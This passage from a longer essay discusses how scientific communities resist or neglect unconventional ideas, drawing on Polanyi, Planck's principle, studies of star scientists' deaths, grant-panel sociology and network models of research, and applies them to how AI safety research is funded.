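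Barber chose cases where scientists had resisted ideas that turned out to be right. He did not try to measure how common resistance is, and he said the cases did not prove that there is more resistance than acceptance in science. A list of resisted ideas that turned out to be wrong might show the same sources of resistance. Kelvin's demand for a mechanical model was a poor reason to doubt Maxwell's theory, but it might also have led him to doubt many worthless ones.

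### Polanyi's theory and his defence of the people who rejected it

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian physical chemist who became a philosopher, had more reason than most to complain about orthodoxy. During the First World War he developed a theory of adsorption, the collecting of gas molecules on the surface of a solid. He proposed that the solid attracts molecules from a distance, so that the gas forms a layer several molecules thick, densest at the surface. He had not heard of the American chemist Irving Langmuir's rival theory, in which molecules attach to fixed sites on the surface in a single layer.

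Polanyi moved to Germany, the centre of his field, and defended the theory before leading experts, including Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber. Physicists had recently concluded that electrical forces hold matter together, and such forces did not seem able to act as his theory required. His measurements agreed with the theory, but the experts thought he had disregarded what was known about the structure of matter. He later said that he had barely survived professionally. In 1930 Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain a type of attraction between atoms that suited the theory. Most chemists still ignored Polanyi's theory for about two more decades. They eventually found it useful for porous solids such as activated carbon, while Langmuir's theory remains the standard account of single layers.

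Polanyi (1963) told this story in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* and concluded that the scientific community could not have avoided the mistake. He argued that science needs an accepted view of the nature of things, and that scientists have to presume evidence against it is faulty, even when they cannot find the fault. He called the authority of scientific opinion indispensable, but admitted that "its dangers are an unceasing menace to scientific progress".

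The fuller argument comes from Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*. In outline:

1. Cranks, frauds and bunglers send in so much work that journals would be swamped if they did not reject it.
2. To keep it out, editors must often refuse a paper merely because its conclusions conflict with current knowledge.
3. Scientists' joint opinion is the best available guide to what is plausible and valuable.
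4. The same opinion also rewards originality, so it leaves room for dissent.
5. Where no such authority exists, research stagnates, and politics and business interfere with appointments and grants.

Polanyi accepted that good work would sometimes suffer as a result, but thought that "these risks have to be taken".

Online posting has weakened the argument about swamped journals, but it still applies to grants and to readers' time.

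To show why scientists must judge claims by their plausibility, Polanyi cited a 1947 paper by another Lord Rayleigh, the son of the one whose name fell off the manuscript. The younger Rayleigh reported simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire passed far more energy to it than physicists thought possible. Physicists could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. The family name, which had won the father a hearing, did not outweigh their confidence in the theory that the son's result contradicted. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by ignoring the result.

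Some invented numbers show why the physicists' disbelief was reasonable. Suppose they gave the effect one chance in a thousand before reading the paper, and that a careful experimenter would certainly detect a real effect but would mistakenly report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. Then the probability that the effect is real, given the report, is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 2%. But Polanyi says the effect, if real, would have been "far more revolutionary" than the discovery of nuclear fission, and a 2% chance of that might easily justify repeating a simple experiment. So implausibility can be a good reason to disbelieve a claim without being a good reason to refuse to test it. Polanyi's argument therefore supports editors, who mainly decide whether a result is believable, better than it supports funders, who decide whether something is worth finding out.

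Polanyi argued that scientists can hold a joint opinion, even though none of them understands more than a small part of science, because each can judge the specialities next to their own. These areas of competence overlap, so uniform standards spread through chains of people who trust one another's judgment. Teplitskiy and colleagues found uneven scores within one discipline, which suggests that the standards are less uniform than Polanyi thought. His own case shows that mistakes can spread in the same way. Chemists had grounds to doubt his theory because physicists, in the neighbouring field, had an incomplete account of the forces between atoms.

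Polanyi also held that science rewards originality, which he defined as the surprise a discovery should cause among scientists. But in his scheme originality counts only among contributions that are already plausible enough, so it cannot help one that has failed on plausibility. He did say that the standards of science invite dissent on particular points while upholding science in general, so a proposal that breaks with one accepted belief should do better than one that breaks with ten.

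Polanyi's warning about life without scientific authority compares strong authority with none, so it is a weak argument against a modest change, such as setting aside 5% of a budget for proposals that experts find implausible. He also wrote that it makes no difference whether money comes from a few sources or many, as long as they all follow scientific opinion. He meant this as reassurance, but it implies that twenty funders who consult the same experts will all make the same mistake.

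Polanyi's own history only partly supports his defence of orthodoxy. In the early 1920s his critics had a serious and reasonable objection from physics. After 1930 that objection had lost most of its force, yet chemists kept ignoring the theory. The need for a common view of nature therefore explains the first decade much better than the two that followed. Polanyi could wait because he had made his name with other research, but a scientist with only one idea might have had to leave the field.

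### Do older scientists hold out?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People now call this Planck's principle. It combines a claim about age (older scientists are slower to change their minds) with a claim about power (a field moves on once they have gone).

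David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim about age in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by comparing British scientists' ages with whether and when they accepted that species evolve after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The holdouts were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution, so it was a poor guide to a scientist's view. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, says the study tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and that age had "no influence", which is a little too strong. The journal also reports that another study found older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones.

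Most of the profession accepted both theories fairly quickly, so they may not be representative of ideas that took longer to gain acceptance. More importantly, a scientist's opinion of a theory is a poor measure of his effect on other people. An eminent professor might accept evolution within a year and still, without meaning to, discourage outsiders from working on his own topic.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

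Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested the claim about power in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about two in five died suddenly.

Azoulay and colleagues defined a dead star's subfields by starting with each paper on which the star was last author (in the life sciences, usually the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death. A search algorithm then used titles, abstracts and keywords to find other papers on the same topic. It did not use citations or co-authorship, so it also found work by people who did not know the star. This gave 3,076 subfields. They built 31,142 comparison subfields in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. They matched the papers on journal, year, number of authors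 and citations, and the living star had to be within five years of the dead star's age. The two groups of subfields had been growing at similar rates until the deaths.

After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everybody else rose by 8.6%. Because co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, the smaller percentage rise offset the larger fall within five years. Research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

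The number of newcomers' papers that reached the most-cited 1% of all papers in their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and many of their papers cited none of the star's. They did not usually overturn the subfield's accepted ideas.

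Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had stayed out mostly because they were unwilling to challenge a dominant figure, rather than because the stars had rejected their work. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The rise in outsiders' papers was about 13% where the star had an above-median number of citations and only about 4%, too small to distinguish from zero, where the star had fewer.

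The star's colleagues may have kept some outsiders away even afterwards. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' work increased by about 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors had sat on NIH panels, but did not increase where more of them had. Outsiders also entered less where the subfield relied heavily on its own literature or its members mostly worked with one another. Many of these differences were not statistically significant. They are also correlations, because stars were not randomly assigned co-authors who had sat on panels.

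Azoulay and colleagues did not ask the outsiders why they had stayed away. The outsiders may have feared a hostile reception, as the researchers suggest, or thought that the star would get to the best problems first. The counts exclude the stars' own papers, so some of the newcomers' work may have replaced what the star would have done. Either way, the researchers found much less evidence that reviewers rejected proposals than that outsiders chose not to enter, and that choice is a form of neglect rather than suppression.

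The gain to science as a whole is also uncertain. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they were giving up work in other subfields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's earlier working paper of the same title concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the 2019 article, Azoulay and colleagues declined to draw policy conclusions. They suggested that gatekeeping might help a young field by giving its members shared assumptions and methods, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage people to risk starting one. They also warned against applying the findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and thought that entry might be easier where people work alone or in very small groups.

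## Later sociologists: how control of money and reputation shapes what is studied

Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders stayed out of a star's subfield even though the star hardly ever sat on the panels that could have rejected them. Sociologists had by then argued for decades that researchers can avoid an area without a hostile referee or a shared theory to keep them out. Researchers pick work that will impress the people they depend on, and a field narrows when there are few such people or when they all want the same kind of work.

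### Whitley on dependence and uncertainty

The British sociologist Whitley (1977), in *Changes in the social and intellectual organisation of the sciences*, wanted sociologists to study how particular social arrangements lead to particular kinds of knowledge. He gave his own answer in a 1984 book, *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences*. A university pays a physicist but cannot judge her results, so it hires and promotes her according to what other physicists think. She therefore works for a reputation among her competitors, and she earns it by getting them to use her results. This is why Whitley called the sciences "reputational work organisations".

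He thought these organisations differ in two main ways. Mutual dependence is how much researchers need one another's approval and resources. Part of it is practical, since they use colleagues' results and methods. The other part, strategic dependence, is the need to persuade colleagues that a problem is worth working on, and it rises when one body controls the money. Task uncertainty is how unclear it is what counts as a good result, either because methods are unreliable or because people disagree about which problems matter. With dependence taken in the strategic sense, Whitley's scheme gives four main combinations:

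| Dependence | Uncertainty | What Whitley expected | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Researchers share reliable methods, and specialities coexist without much fighting over which matters most | Twentieth-century chemistry |
| High | Low | Researchers agree on a ranking of problems and compete hard over the top few | Physics since 1945 |
| Low | High | Researchers choose their own topics and methods, and their results are hard to compare | Management studies |
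| High | High | A few leaders run rival schools and control jobs and publication within them | German psychology before 1933 |

In a field that is high on both, a student needs the support of the head of her school to get a job, and there is no agreed test she could use to show that the head is wrong. Whitley expected such a field to have several small orthodoxies rather than one large one.

AI safety seems to belong in the last row. A few funders pay for much of the work, and nobody can yet check whether today's methods would keep a far more capable system safe. If Whitley was right, the field should have rival schools, so critics who see a single consensus need to explain what sustains that consensus.

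Economics suggests one possible explanation. Whitley treated it as a mixed case: economists can seldom settle an empirical question for good, but they agree closely on which theoretical problems carry prestige. He thought uniform training and control of the leading journals maintained this agreement, while messier empirical work went on in applied specialities of lower status. *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (2007), a blog post on his theory, groups economics with physics as a hierarchical field. Economists can keep their priorities for a long time because no awkward result counts decisively against those priorities.

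Whitley's types are a way of sorting cases, and there is little quantitative evidence for them. Colavizza, Franssen and van Leeuwen (2018), in *An empirical investigation of the Tribes and their Territories*, tested a related theory that contrasts "urban" specialities, where many researchers crowd into a few topics, with "rural" ones, where they spread over many small topics. They compared ten specialities and found that papers in the humanities overlapped less in their references and wording, as the theory predicts. That shows how crowded the topics are, but not whether dependence on colleagues caused the crowding. *Emerging Search Regimes* (2011) treats co-authorship as a sign of mutual dependence and reports an average of about six authors per genomics paper. But co-authorship reflects the help researchers need to finish an experiment, which is different from needing their colleagues'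 approval.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu put more emphasis on power. In a 1975 article he described scientific authority as a form of capital, which researchers earn through colleagues' recognition, invest, and exchange for other things such as posts. For example, a professor might make her name with a statistical method. Journals then ask her to referee papers, and her students get jobs on her recommendation and go on to use and cite the method. If a newcomer shows that the method is unreliable, she could lose much of this recognition and influence, and she may sincerely find his evidence weak. The newcomer can gain modest but steady recognition by extending her method, or he can attack it and gain a great deal if he succeeds.

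Bourdieu later wrote that a scientist's only audience is usually "the researchers most capable of listening to him" (quoted in Koch and Peterson's 2024 history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*). So those best able to judge a newcomer's work often have the most to lose from it. In Bourdieu's account, scientists have a stake in what counts as good science, whereas the famous scientists Merton described mostly received extra credit without asking for it.

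### Inside the grant panel

For *New Light on Old Boys* (1991), Travis and Collins sat in on committees of the British Science and Engineering Research Council, which then awarded much of the country's public research money. People had long accused such committees of favouring friends and colleagues from the same universities. Travis and Collins thought this mattered less than what they called cognitive cronyism, favouring one's own school of thought. In the discussions they observed, a decision could depend on which school people belonged to.

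If a panel member favours a friend over an equally good stranger who does the same sort of work, the money goes to a different university but pays for much the same science. If he favours his own school of thought, he changes what gets studied. Conflict-of-interest rules do not catch this second kind of favouritism, because he may never have met the applicant he helps and may vote against a friend. Hiding the applicant's name does not prevent it either, because the proposal shows which school of thought it comes from. Travis and Collins expected this favouritism to matter most in interdisciplinary work, scientific controversies and risky new lines of research.

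A member who marks down a rival school may be right about it. An observer in the room cannot rule this out, and neither could Teplitskiy and colleagues in their later study of journal reviews.

The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how panels reach agreement when their members come from different disciplines. For *How Professors Think* (2009), she interviewed members of twelve American panels that awarded fellowships and grants in the social sciences and humanities, and she watched some of them at work. Members followed unwritten rules. They deferred to whoever knew the applicant's subject best, tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline, and avoided pushing their personal tastes too hard. They thought the results were fair largely because they had followed these rules. They all valued originality, but humanities scholars usually meant a fresh approach, while social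 scientists were more likely to count a new method as original too. Members also tended to see excellence in work that resembled their own.

Deference makes a panel's agreement weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. If four members follow the one expert, a unanimous vote of five reflects only one person's judgment. An expert from a rival school who practices cognitive cronyism then has something close to a veto. The statistician who adapts a method from counting fish has a different problem, because a panel of AI researchers may have no ecologist to defer to. Lamont's panels judged work in the humanities and social sciences, and scientists may behave differently, but any panel with one specialist per subject has some reason to defer.

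### Stanford's three steps

In Whitley's terms, each of Stanford's three historical steps made scientists more dependent on one another. The first was the rise of paid scientific careers in the nineteenth century. Stanford points out that many earlier scientists were doctors, clergymen or professors whose job was to pass on knowledge, and that members of early scientific societies paid to belong. Charles Darwin was a gentleman amateur and Gregor Mendel a monk. Patrons sometimes restricted what a researcher could study, but few knew enough to restrict methods or theories. The new professionals set themselves apart from amateurs partly by narrowing which questions and answers counted as scientific.

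This is good evidence that amateurs had more freedom, but not that they used it to propose more rival theories. Stanford would need some count of theories before and after to show that, and he does not offer one. The amateurs were also few and, as he notes, exclusive.

The second step came after the Second World War, when governments began to pay for research project by project. Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report led to the NSF, had promised "the free play of free intellects". Stanford argues that project grants worked against this and restrict research more than Kuhn's normal science does. Grant applicants need their colleagues' approval before they start, whereas nineteenth-century professors needed it only for finished work. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have let him build his 72-inch bubble chamber, a particle detector. In one survey of NSF applicants, two-thirds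 agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research because such proposals seldom get good reviews. Travis and Collins, who cited the survey, expected people who believe this to play down what is new in their applications or change their plans, so the belief could narrow research even if it were false.

Stanford gives more weight to complaints from the officials who run the system than to those from rejected applicants, who have a reason to complain. Raynard Kington, then acting director of the NIH, said in 2009 that the agency's system was very good at ruling out bad research but probably discouraged transformative work. Officials see many more proposals than any applicant does, but they cannot know how the rejected ones would have turned out.

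Many researchers also get around the system by using one grant to start the work they will propose in the next. Stanford acknowledges this, but objects that it leaves unorthodox research to the gaps between main projects. Panels do fund some long shots. In the early 1990s most physicists doubted that anyone could make a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single wave. Wolfgang Ketterle won NSF money to try anyway, and in 2001 he shared a Nobel prize for the result. He did not depend on a panel alone, though, because he also had funds from his university and a laboratory that his former professor had handed over to him.

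Stanford's third step is the growth of very large projects and laboratories. When many people apply together, the most cautious of them limits how far the proposal can depart from accepted theory. A laboratory head who takes a chance on an unorthodox idea also puts the careers of junior staff at risk. In a survey at a Texas cancer centre, 31.4% of trainees said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when their data did not support it. Young scientists also wait longer to run their own projects. The median age at which researchers with PhDs first led an NIH grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002, and the share of competitive awards going to scientists under 40 fell from over half to under 17% between 1980 and 2003.

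Those ages matter for Stanford's argument only if younger scientists have more unorthodox ideas, as Kuhn believed. The applicants may also have been getting older as a group. There is better evidence for the hierarchy than for its effects. One possible effect is that cautious laboratories win more grants and so train more of the next generation. Philosophers have since modelled this process mathematically.

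Stanford would keep project grants but move some of the money to prizes and to awards that back a person rather than a project. He doubts that funders achieve much by asking the usual panels to look for "transformative" proposals, as the NSF has done. He accepts that his plan would fund more unsuccessful research.

### Should people who trust current theories welcome caution?

Stanford argues that whether that loss is worth accepting depends on an old dispute in philosophy. Scientific realists hold that important parts of today's best theories are at least approximately true. If they are right, a search for a radically different theory will probably fail, and realists can be "cavalier or even enthusiastic" about conservatism. For example, an astronomer who is sure that dark matter exists would see little point in funding colleagues to look for a theory of gravity that doesn't need it.

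Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, replies that the chance of success is only part of the calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a search finds a radically different and better theory, *S* the value of finding one, and *F* the value of looking and failing. The search is then worth

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Realists put *p* lower than their opponents do, but Dellsén argues that they should put *S* and *F* higher. A realist expects a theory that beats the current one in tests to be close to the truth, so finding it would be a gain in knowledge, whereas an anti-realist such as Stanford expects the new theory to prove false too. A failed search is also worth more to the realist. If able people look hard for an alternative and find none, that is some evidence for the current theory. Stanford has to discount this evidence because he thinks scientists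 are bad at imagining alternatives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anti-realist puts *p* at 0.3, *S* at 50 and *F* at 2, which makes the search worth 16.4. If a realist puts *p* at only 0.1, but *S* at 100 and *F* at 10, the search is worth 19. If the realist lowers *p* to 0.05, it is worth 14.5, less than it is to the anti-realist, as Stanford holds. Dellsén accepts that either side could value the search more. He claims only that Stanford cannot infer a low value for the search from a low chance of success.

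The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but a funder with a fixed budget has to compare the search for alternatives with conventional work. Dellsén allows that realists may value conventional work more highly too, so his argument does not determine how to divide the money. His point about failed searches is still useful to AI safety, which has few theories with the kind of track record that makes realism attractive. Funders have more reason to trust a standard method if capable people have tried to replace it and failed, which can only happen if someone funds the attempt.

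### Narrowing without a shared belief

Kuhn attributed resistance to new ideas to scientists' existing beliefs, and Merton attributed the neglect of some work to its authors being little known. Even without these effects, a field can narrow because its researchers depend on a few sources of approval. Suppose a researcher thinks her own unusual idea is worth three times as much as a conventional project, but expects a 10% chance of funding for her idea and a 40% chance for the conventional project. Her idea's expected value is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, compared with 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the conventional project, so she proposes the conventional one. Fifty colleagues might make the same calculation and each give up a different idea. Their proposals would look like a consensus, although they agree only on what the funder likes. A survey of their private opinions would show that they favor different projects.

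A second funder changes her choice only if its staff have different tastes. If they decide independently but offer the same odds as the first funder, her chance of at least one grant rises to 19% for the unusual idea and 64% for the conventional one. The conventional idea is still worth more to her, at 0.64 compared with 0.57. If the second funder's staff would instead give the unusual idea a 30% chance, her chance of at least one grant for it is 37%. The idea is then worth 1.11 to her, so she proposes it.

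Evidence that this happens in practice is harder to find. According to *Why Funding?*, researchers who study performance-based university funding still lack a framework for establishing clear causal links between that funding and the content of research.

Koch and Peterson's history offers a suggestive case from machine learning, the field from which much AI safety work grew. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers belonged to competing camps with their own theories, and the US government funded them generously with little oversight. When the results disappointed, funders cut back. Officials then pushed the field towards benchmarks, shared datasets on which researchers compete to make the most accurate predictions. Researchers could leave their theoretical disagreements unsettled as long as they reported scores on the same tests. Large technology companies later invested heavily in data and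 computing power, and Koch and Peterson argue that the field ended up with a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of AI evaluation, includes a passage in which they write that where only record scores win prestigious publications, the safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods".

Koch and Peterson also say that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up control of their agenda, and largely because they gave it up. Some of the methods that faded may simply have worked less well. Still, funders could tell whether a speech recogniser had improved, but they often cannot tell whether AI safety research has made anything safer.

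## Models of how much disagreement a field needs

Nobody can rerun a science under different rules, so philosophers model simple communities of researchers, on paper or by computer, and change one rule at a time. Their models bear mainly on premise 5, that the field explores less than would serve its aims. In several of them, a community loses a good approach even though nobody is biased against it. If that can happen in AI safety, critics could argue for premise 5 without relying on premise 2, that experts rate unconventional proposals below their merit.

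### Splitting the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, discussed the chemists who gave up phlogiston for oxygen. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, he imagined that the evidence slightly favoured phlogiston until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment of Lavoisier's shifted the balance to 0.51 for oxygen and 0.49 for phlogiston. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch when the news arrives. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but nobody is left working on a theory that is almost as likely to be right. Kitcher argued that the community may do better if some members pursue the less likely theory.

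Suppose ten chemists want to solve a problem, and only one of two methods can work. If all ten use method A, they have a 60% chance of solving it. If two of them switch to method B, the eight still using A have a 56% chance and the two using B have a 14% chance, so the field's overall chance rises to 70%.

The two chemists might switch out of ambition. If only one person will get credit for the solution, each of the ten has a 6% chance of it while they all work on A. A chemist who tries B alone might have 8%. When a second joins her, each has 7%, the same as the eight who stayed. A third would raise B's chance of success to perhaps 18%, or 6% for each of the three, so he stays with A. Michael Strevens later defended the priority rule, the custom of crediting only the first person to make a discovery, partly on these grounds, arguing that it leads scientists to divide themselves among projects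 in a way that benefits everyone.

Ambition may not spread researchers out enough, though. If the third chemist's move would raise B's chance by 4 points and lower A's by 3, the field would gain even though he would not. Someone who cared only about solving the problem would still move. Many AI safety researchers say they want to prevent harm more than they want credit, and if so, they could spread out without a prize.

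These models assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how a project's chance of success depends on that number. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project page by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening these two assumptions undoes the conclusion about the priority rule. A small, closely connected field nearly meets the first assumption, since people can more or less list who works on what. It does not meet the second, because nobody knows whether two more people would raise agent foundations' chance of success by 6 percentage points or not at all. The priority rule also needs a recognisable end point, which is clear for a theorem but not for making an AI system safe.

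### Dropping the better method too soon

The researchers in a model by Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, never knowingly work on a method they think is worse. He adapted the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works like this:

1. Each researcher chooses between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse.
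2. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better, and uses it if that belief is above 50%.
3. Those who use it see how often it works. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and on those of the colleagues they are linked to.
4. They repeat this until everyone has gone back to the old method or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

Researchers learn nothing about the new method by working on the old one, so once they have all gone back to the old one, nobody is collecting the evidence that could change their minds.

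Zollman illustrated this with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try it. The treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46%, and they abandon the better treatment for good. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

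Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Five groups each try the new method ten times, and a group gives up on it after fewer than five successes. Each group has about a 26% chance of giving up through bad luck. If each group looks only at its own results, the chance that all five give up is 0.26⁵, or about 0.1%. If they pool all fifty trials and give up together after fewer than 25 successes, the chance is about 20%.

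Pooling improves the average decision by lowering each group's chance of dropping the better method from 26% to 20%. But if the pooled groups drop it, they all drop it at the same time, so nobody is left to discover the mistake.

Separation has a cost, which is clearest when the new method is really worse and works only 45% of the time:

| True success rate of the new method | All five drop it after one round, acting separately | All five drop it after one round, pooling results |
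|---|---|---|
| 55% (better than the old one) | 0.1% | 20% |
| 45% (worse than the old one) | 3% | 72% |

When groups work separately, at least one is nearly always working on a bad method, and they are also slow to adopt a good one. On average, 1.3 of the five groups give up on the better method after the first round and stay with the old one unless they eventually hear from the others.

Zollman therefore compared connected communities with different numbers of links. In some, each researcher heard from two neighbours in a circle, and in others everyone heard from everyone. The circles were more reliable but slower. With ten researchers and a new method that worked 50.1% of the time, about 97% of circles settled on the better method, compared with about 89% of fully connected groups. He also tested every possible network of up to six people. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks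 had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two, while the fastest were fully connected or nearly so.

A good community in this model has transient diversity, meaning it keeps trying several approaches long enough to learn which is better and then converges. Having few links between researchers is only one way to achieve this. In a later version of the model, researchers with strong initial opinions did just as well, because a few bad results did not put them off. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many other things that help teams, such as reluctance to change and errors in passing on solutions, also help by maintaining this diversity.

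The researchers who drop the better method judge it fairly on the evidence they have and do not object to its novelty, so they are not suppressing it. Defenders of expert review could therefore be right that a panel was unbiased even if critics are also right that the field lost a better method.

### When sharing does no harm

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many more settings. It found that fewer links help only when learning is hard, because there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, or the two methods are nearly equal. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle had lost its advantage by the time the new method's success rate reached 52.5%. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group still found the better method 99.12% of the time. The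 circle always found it but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

The advantage is thus often largest when choosing the worse method does little harm. If the new method works 50.1% of the time, a community that wrongly abandons it loses one success per thousand trials. The loss is serious only when a clearly better method has had few trials, as in the example of the five groups. The model also keeps each method's success rate constant. A real approach may start out barely better than its rival and improve after years of work, and dropping it early would then do more harm than the model implies.

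AI safety now has over a thousand full-time researchers, but a single research direction may have very few. Agent foundations, which produces a handful of conference papers a year, could fall within the range where sharing does harm.

Rosenstock and colleagues nonetheless thought it odd to respond to scarce data by hiding some of it. They preferred that researchers keep testing both methods, or that a community set how much evidence it needs before dropping one. If the five groups pooled all their results but agreed not to decide until they had 500 trials, their chance of abandoning the better method would fall from 20% to about 1%. However, they might have to run up to 500 trials of a method that turns out to be worse. A funder could apply the same rule by promising a new direction several years of support before judging it.

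Real examples of the effect are hard to find. Zollman's own example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors supposedly dropped after one influential negative study. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann found in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (2021) that researchers had largely abandoned the theory before that study appeared. There is some laboratory support for the effect. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) cites several experiments in which people searching for the best solution to a puzzle sometimes did better as a group when they saw less of one another's work.

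### When opinions travel instead of results

Unlike the researchers in these models, AI safety researchers mostly can't count successes, because nobody knows how many disasters a method has prevented. They still read about one another's experiments, but when they discuss which direction is promising, they are largely exchanging opinions.

Zollman's review covers models in which people repeatedly move their opinion towards the average of their neighbours' opinions. They end up counting well-connected people's views several times, because the same view reaches them by several routes. Two experiments confirmed that group estimates lean towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections. If AI safety works like this, a few well-known researchers could shape its priorities without rejecting anything, even if everyone listened to them in good faith.

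A related model applies to funders who decide one after another. In it, several people each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth, and you draw two blue and one red. The first three people have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your own draw, and the second probably saw more red than blue as well. You should therefore say "red", and so should everyone after you. The group can settle on the wrong colour even though everyone's draws together pointed to the right one. In experiments, groups waste information in roughly this way.

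Suppose four funders consider the same unusual proposal in turn. If the fourth knows that the other three declined but not why, she may reasonably decline too, even though the third was only following the first two. The applicant's four refusals then contain little more information than two. This bears on premise 4, that people whom experts turn down have no adequate second route. The funders could avoid the problem by scoring proposals before they learn what the others decided, or by sharing their reasons along with their decisions.

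### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled a research topic as a hilly landscape. Each spot is an approach, similar approaches are close together, and a spot's height is how significant its results would be. Simulated researchers start at random spots and can see only the spots around them. Some are followers, who prefer to move to higher spots that others have already tried, and some are mavericks, who avoid spots that anyone has tried.

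The mavericks found the hilltops much faster. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also "stimulate followers to greater levels of epistemic production", and that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson reported in 2015 that the model's computer program did not carry out the followers' rule as the article described it, which made followers look worse than they should. They also argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that the model had not shown any benefit from dividing the work. In the same year, Johanna Thoma pointed out that the original model implied that everybody should be a maverick. She attributed this to the assumption that researchers can see and reach only the approaches next to their own. When she let them look and move further, a mixture of mavericks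 and followers did do better, which is the conclusion the original model had made popular without supporting it.

Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found that variety among researchers helps only when the problem is difficult enough. If the landscape is a single smooth hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top. If it has many hills, a researcher can get stuck on a low one, while colleagues who started elsewhere may find a higher one. AI safety is presumably a hard problem, so the models give some reason to want variety in it. Adrian Currie has made a similar case about research on existential risk.

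But these simulated researchers can directly measure how good their current approach is, and they don't need a grant to try another. An AI safety researcher often learns how good an approach is only from colleagues' opinions of it. If a funder has to approve each change of approach and prefers those that others have explored, even a researcher inclined to be a maverick will behave like a follower.

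Zollman notes that exploration is also a public good, in the economist's sense. The explorer risks spending time on a worse approach, while the whole field learns from the result, so people left to themselves will explore too little. Remco Heesen argued in *The Credit Incentive to Be a Maverick* (2019) that offering more credit for bold work may not solve this. He treated mavericks as scientists who care more about the size of a reward than about how soon or how surely they will get it. In his deliberately simple model, credit incentives cannot change the mixture of mavericks and followers, and there is no particular reason to expect that mixture to be the one a field needs. He found a way around this result but thought the workaround had serious drawbacks.

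### Which research groups multiply

Rewards can change a field even if no scientist responds to them, because successful groups train more successors. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) models this with 100 laboratories, about half conservative and half risk-taking. A conservative laboratory succeeds in 80% of its projects and earns 1 unit of credit for each success. Risk-taking laboratories succeed much less often, and many never do, but a success earns them between 2 and 20 units. In each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. The laboratory with the most credit in another sample then founds a new one like itself.

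In one set of runs, risk-taking laboratories did as well as cautious ones even when risky work earned an average of only 0.5 units per project, compared with 0.8 for conservative work. Only the top laboratories reproduced, and although most risk-takers earned little, the few most successful laboratories were usually risk-takers. Stronger competition gave the risk-takers a further advantage. Stanford had suggested that competition makes science more conservative, which may still be true of the choices individual scientists make.

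The result changed when O'Connor made risky success hard to pass on. A student can learn to catalogue salamanders from a biologist who does it, but can't count on repeating Einstein's success after studying with him. In runs where a risk-taker's student usually started with a new, probably low, chance of success, conservative laboratories tended to take over even without a panel rejecting anyone.

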